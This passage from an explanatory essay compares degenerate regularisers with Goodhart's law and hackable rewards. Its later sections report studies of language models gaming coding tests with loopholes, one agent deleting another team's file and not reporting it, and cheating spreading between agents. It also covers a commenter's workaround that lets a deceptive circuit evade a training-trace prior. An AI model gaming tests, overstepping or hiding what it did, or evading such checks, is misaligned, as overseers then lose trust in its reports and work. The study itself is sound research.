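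Training may also never reach the solution, as with BYOL's constant code, or may approach it too slowly. Whether training reaches it depends on the optimiser, the starting weights and the length of the run, so the third premise is the hardest to establish in general.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The last column of the table gives the penalty failure that most closely matches each one.

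| Variant | How the measure and the goal come apart | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for an inexact measure also selects for its errors | Low-rank batches that pass SIGReg |
| Extremal | Extreme values lie where the usual relationship no longer holds | Absorption, collapse |
| Causal | An intervention changes the measure without the expected effect on the goal | Rescaling |
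| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals acts on the measure | An encoder trained against an adversary |

Rescaling fits a form of the causal variant that Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. In their example, a teacher changes students' grades without improving their learning. Shrinking a code likewise lowers L1 but leaves the same units active in the same proportions. Rescaling could also be called extremal, because L1 tracks sparsity only among codes of similar size, although the values need not be extreme and a modest shrinkage is enough in the plane example.

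The extremal variant suits absorption better. It includes measures based on a simplified relationship that is roughly right where people first observed it and wrong further out. Sparsity looked like a good measure because sparse features seemed easier to interpret than single neurons. Chanin and colleagues then found more absorption in sparser SAEs. The match is imperfect, since any positive λ favours absorption when one concept implies another. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. Absorption was harder to anticipate than rescaling, which Olshausen described in 1996, but it seems to grow gradually.

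In joint-embedding training, the task loss itself is the proxy that fails. A lower loss went with better codes among LeJEPA runs, where a penalty keeps the codes spread out, but with worse codes in de Melo Costa and colleagues' linear encoders. The relationship seems to reverse as codes approach a constant, which Manheim and Garrabrant would call a change in regime. The comparison is only suggestive, because the LeJEPA runs and the linear encoders minimised different losses.

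For the regressional variant, suppose a measure equals the goal plus independent noise, and the goal and the noise are both Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A candidate that scores 4 has an expected goal value of only 2. Similarly, Das and Chaudhari's low-rank batches had a lower SIGReg than any real Gaussian batch. The optimiser had removed the random fluctuations that real samples have, which lowered SIGReg by more than the missing dimensions raised it.

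None of these failures needs a second agent. An encoder trained against an adversary comes closest, but its only objective is the loss that the designer wrote. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticises the adversarial category as too broad, and notes that it is defined by agents while the others are defined statistically. It also questions whether regressional errors are what Goodhart had in mind.

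The variants do not indicate how much harm results. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. Rescaling by itself looks like a weak case, because it leaves the code no less sparse. Absorption looks like a strong case, because a feature that had detected every word with S stops detecting some of them.

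### Hackable rewards

Reinforcement learning has the most developed theory of such failures. In this kind of training, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the optimiser adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to increase the expected total. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward with the proxy that the designer wrote. If J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected totals under the two rewards, the pair is hackable when there are policies π and π′ such that

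J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, moving from one policy to the other can improve the proxy and make the true result worse.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. One proxy counts only the attic, and another counts the attic and the bedroom. The last row of the table adds a policy that cleans the attic with probability one half.

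| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Attic only | Attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. The two-room proxy is unhackable as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room. In that case, ignoring the kitchen changes the difference in reward between two policies by at most 1, and any nonzero difference under the proxy is at least 1. If the robot can also act at random, the two-room proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic half the time above cleaning the kitchen every time, even though the true reward is only half as large.

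Skalse and colleagues prove that this is typical. If the set of policies contains some policy and all small variations of it, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. If the set is finite and the policies do not all behave alike, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and does not give them all the same total.

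The proof relies on the expected total reward being a linear function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two linear functions rank policies differently, there is always a direction in which one rises and the other falls. For the robot, adding half a visit to the attic and dropping one visit to the kitchen raises the two-room proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5.

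### Hackable penalties

The theorem does not apply directly to penalties, because they are not linear functions of the weights, but a local version needs only smoothness. Let P be a smooth measure of the intended property. Wherever R and P both have non-zero slopes, some small step lowers both, unless R falls fastest in exactly the direction in which P rises fastest. This exception can hold throughout a region only if R and P rank neighbouring networks identically, so a smooth penalty that ranks them differently is hackable almost by definition.

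However, the global result can fail for regularisers. If the intended property is a large standard deviation in a single unit, VICReg's variance term is unhackable, because a lower penalty never goes with a smaller deviation. But the term does not rank all codes as the deviation does, since it is zero for deviations of both 1.2 and 1.5. This could not happen with rewards, because a linear function that is constant over a region is constant everywhere. The term is still hackable if the intended property is useful information, because a unit can vary widely without carrying any.

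Restricting the set of networks can also make a penalty safe. The table shows the plane example again, with the sparse encoder, B, rotated away from its best position. "Largest share" is the larger unit's share of the total absolute output for the point (1, 1).

| Rotation | Largest share | L1 | L1 if the code is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 15° | 79% | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| 30° | 63% | 1.93 | 0.97 |
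| 45° | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |

If the encoder can only rotate, L1 rises whenever the share falls, so the two rank the encoders identically. If it can also shrink, the halved code at 45° has a lower L1 than the full-size code at 0°, so the penalty is hackable. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the possible policies or the optimisation. Fixed norms and tied weights limit the possible encoders, and early stopping limits the optimisation.

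Hackability also doesn't account for the task loss or for which steps training takes. The step that lowers both R and P may raise the task loss by more than it lowers the penalty, or training may never take it. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) later defined reward hacking by two conditions. The proxy and the true reward must be correlated under a base policy, and optimising the proxy must produce a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. For a regulariser, the base policy corresponds to a network trained without the penalty. If clustering accuracy stands in for the true reward, Haeffele and colleagues' penalty meets the second condition on the Extended Yale B faces, where accuracy fell, but not on COIL100. The test for a degenerate optimum is broader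 because it also counts penalties that leave the property unchanged.

### Reward hacking in language models

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, measured the gap between proxy and goal during training. They trained language models to solve programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. For example, a solution could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeded. They measured real success with a complete set of tests that played no part in the reward. The pass rate on the rewarded tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and fell to 0.12.

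This resembles the extremal variant, since the proxy and the goal improved together at first. But the model also learned skills that have no counterpart in an autoencoder. Before cheating became frequent, it got better at judging whether a solution was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests, and then at finding loopholes. Removing the internal directions associated with these skills reduced cheating. When Beigi and colleagues switched to the complete tests, cheating subsided but the skills remained, and cheating quickly returned once they restored the old reward.

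Rescaling does not require such a model of the overseer. An L1 penalty shrinks the code even in a two-weight autoencoder, which cannot represent a designer's intentions. Reward hacking can also begin without a model of the overseer. In one sequence of outputs from Beigi and colleagues, the model used the always-equal object at step 40, apparently believing that this solved the task. It first wrote at step 140 that the solution was wrong but would pass.

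Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which trained agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest figure, 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

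All the agents faced the same scenarios, so the existence of a shortcut cannot by itself explain why some took it much more often than others. The tracker does not show which differences in training mattered. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides better evidence by comparing two models built on the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining, did so in 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

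*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling different kinds of reward hacking into one rate, because exploiting visible tests and tampering with the environment have different mechanisms. The paper also covers cases where a model neglects a quality that nobody measures, which can happen without a malicious agent. These cases most closely resemble a degenerate regulariser, and averages such as Gray Swan's may reveal little about them.

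### What a designer can know in advance

A regulariser is a formula, so before training its designer can list the changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same, such as rescaling a unit or rotating a linear code, and calculate how each affects the penalty. If a change alters the penalty but not the property it is meant to encourage, the designer has found a fault. For L1, this takes a few lines of algebra, and the remedy follows from the result. Loopholes in a programming environment are harder to list. One of Thaman's agents found the answers in a metadata file that the task description never mentioned. Closing such gaps once they were known cut the exploit rate by 87.7% without reducing task success.

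The network also cannot alter the formula of its own penalty. Shrinking a code, for example, changes the value of L1 but not its definition. By contrast, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how models under stronger optimisation progress from exploiting a judge's biases to tampering with the tests or tools. The exceptions are penalties with learned parts. When an adversary supplies the penalty, for instance, the encoder's training affects what the adversary learns to detect.

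Reward hacking can also spread between agents, whereas one autoencoder shrinking its code does not lead another to do the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before agents could see any teammates' work, 33% cheated. Among those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

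Even when a regulariser's formula is known, its consequences are hard to foresee. L1 had been in use for decades before researchers described absorption in SAEs, and they could not have found it by listing the network's symmetries. Merging "starts with S" into the feature for "short" preserves the reconstruction only because "short" always starts with S. If an activation contained the direction for "short" without the one for "starts with S", the merged feature would reconstruct it wrongly. Predicting absorption therefore requires knowledge of the data as well as the network.

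### Training-trace priors

A proposal from AI safety research shows how a reasonable preference can become a poor penalty. The post *training trace priors* concerns models that behave well during training and pursue a different goal afterwards. Such a model needs some part that decides when to switch. In a circuit of logic gates, this could be a gate that always outputs false in training but true in later use, as *training trace priors and speed priors* explains. The original post therefore proposes a prior, a rule that makes some circuits more probable than others before anyone considers how well they perform:

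P ∝ exp(−Σ_i Σ_j p_i(j) ln p_i(j))

where p_i(j) is the share of training inputs on which gate i outputs j. The exponent is zero for a gate that never changes and 0.69 for one that is true half the time. The post exempts constant input wires, because a circuit may need them to compute anything useful.

Suppose that every training image shows a dog. A search through circuits can immediately find one that outputs "dog" through a constant wire. This circuit satisfies the prior honestly because it has no untested gates. Gradient descent cannot jump straight to such a solution. A neural network starts with random weights, so its units respond differently to each image, and a penalty that keeps every unit active half the time works against the changes that the task requires. A commenter suggested that the network might first find a scrambled arrangement with the right statistics and only then learn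 the task. By then, honest and deceptive networks would satisfy the penalty equally well, so the penalty would no longer favour honesty. The post's author agreed that what is well behaved for circuits "can be very bad" for networks.

The same commenter described an explicit way around the prior, which is to build two copies of the circuit, one with every output reversed, swap their roles at random for each input, and discard the reversed answer. Every gate is then true half the time, even if the original gate never changed. For each constant gate, the exponent rises from 0 to 1.39 because two gates now contribute 0.69 each, so P quadruples. The author replied that a penalty on circuit size would rule out such doubling, but worried about workarounds that need only a few extra gates, such as evaluating the decision to switch in a different place for each input.

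The preferred version of the prior is milder and only requires each gate to give each output some minimum number of times. This removes the push towards 50%, but such a count has no obvious slope for gradient descent to follow. All of these are thought experiments, which show that degenerate solutions exist but not that training would find them.

### Does the optimiser exploit anything?

The commenter described the network as "'fooling' the regularizer from your perspective". The inner quotation marks point to an objection to the whole comparison. The objection is that an optimiser does exactly what it should when it minimises its loss, so calling this exploitation only means that someone wrote a bad loss.

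The reply is that the optimiser works only from the written loss, so a reduction the designer would reject counts as much as one the designer wanted. Both sides can accept this and still disagree about whether the designer could have written a better loss. For rescaling, a better loss exists. Anthropic weights the L1 penalty by the length of each decoder column, which removes the fault, so "badly written" is a fair description of plain L1 with unconstrained decoder columns. But nobody has a formula for interpretability, so a penalty corrected for absorption is still a proxy, and its faults may take years to find.

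"Exploiting" has a more literal meaning in Beigi and colleagues' experiment. Their optimiser had no more access to the designer's intention than the one that trains an autoencoder, but it produced a model that could write that a solution was wrong and still submit it because the tests would accept it.
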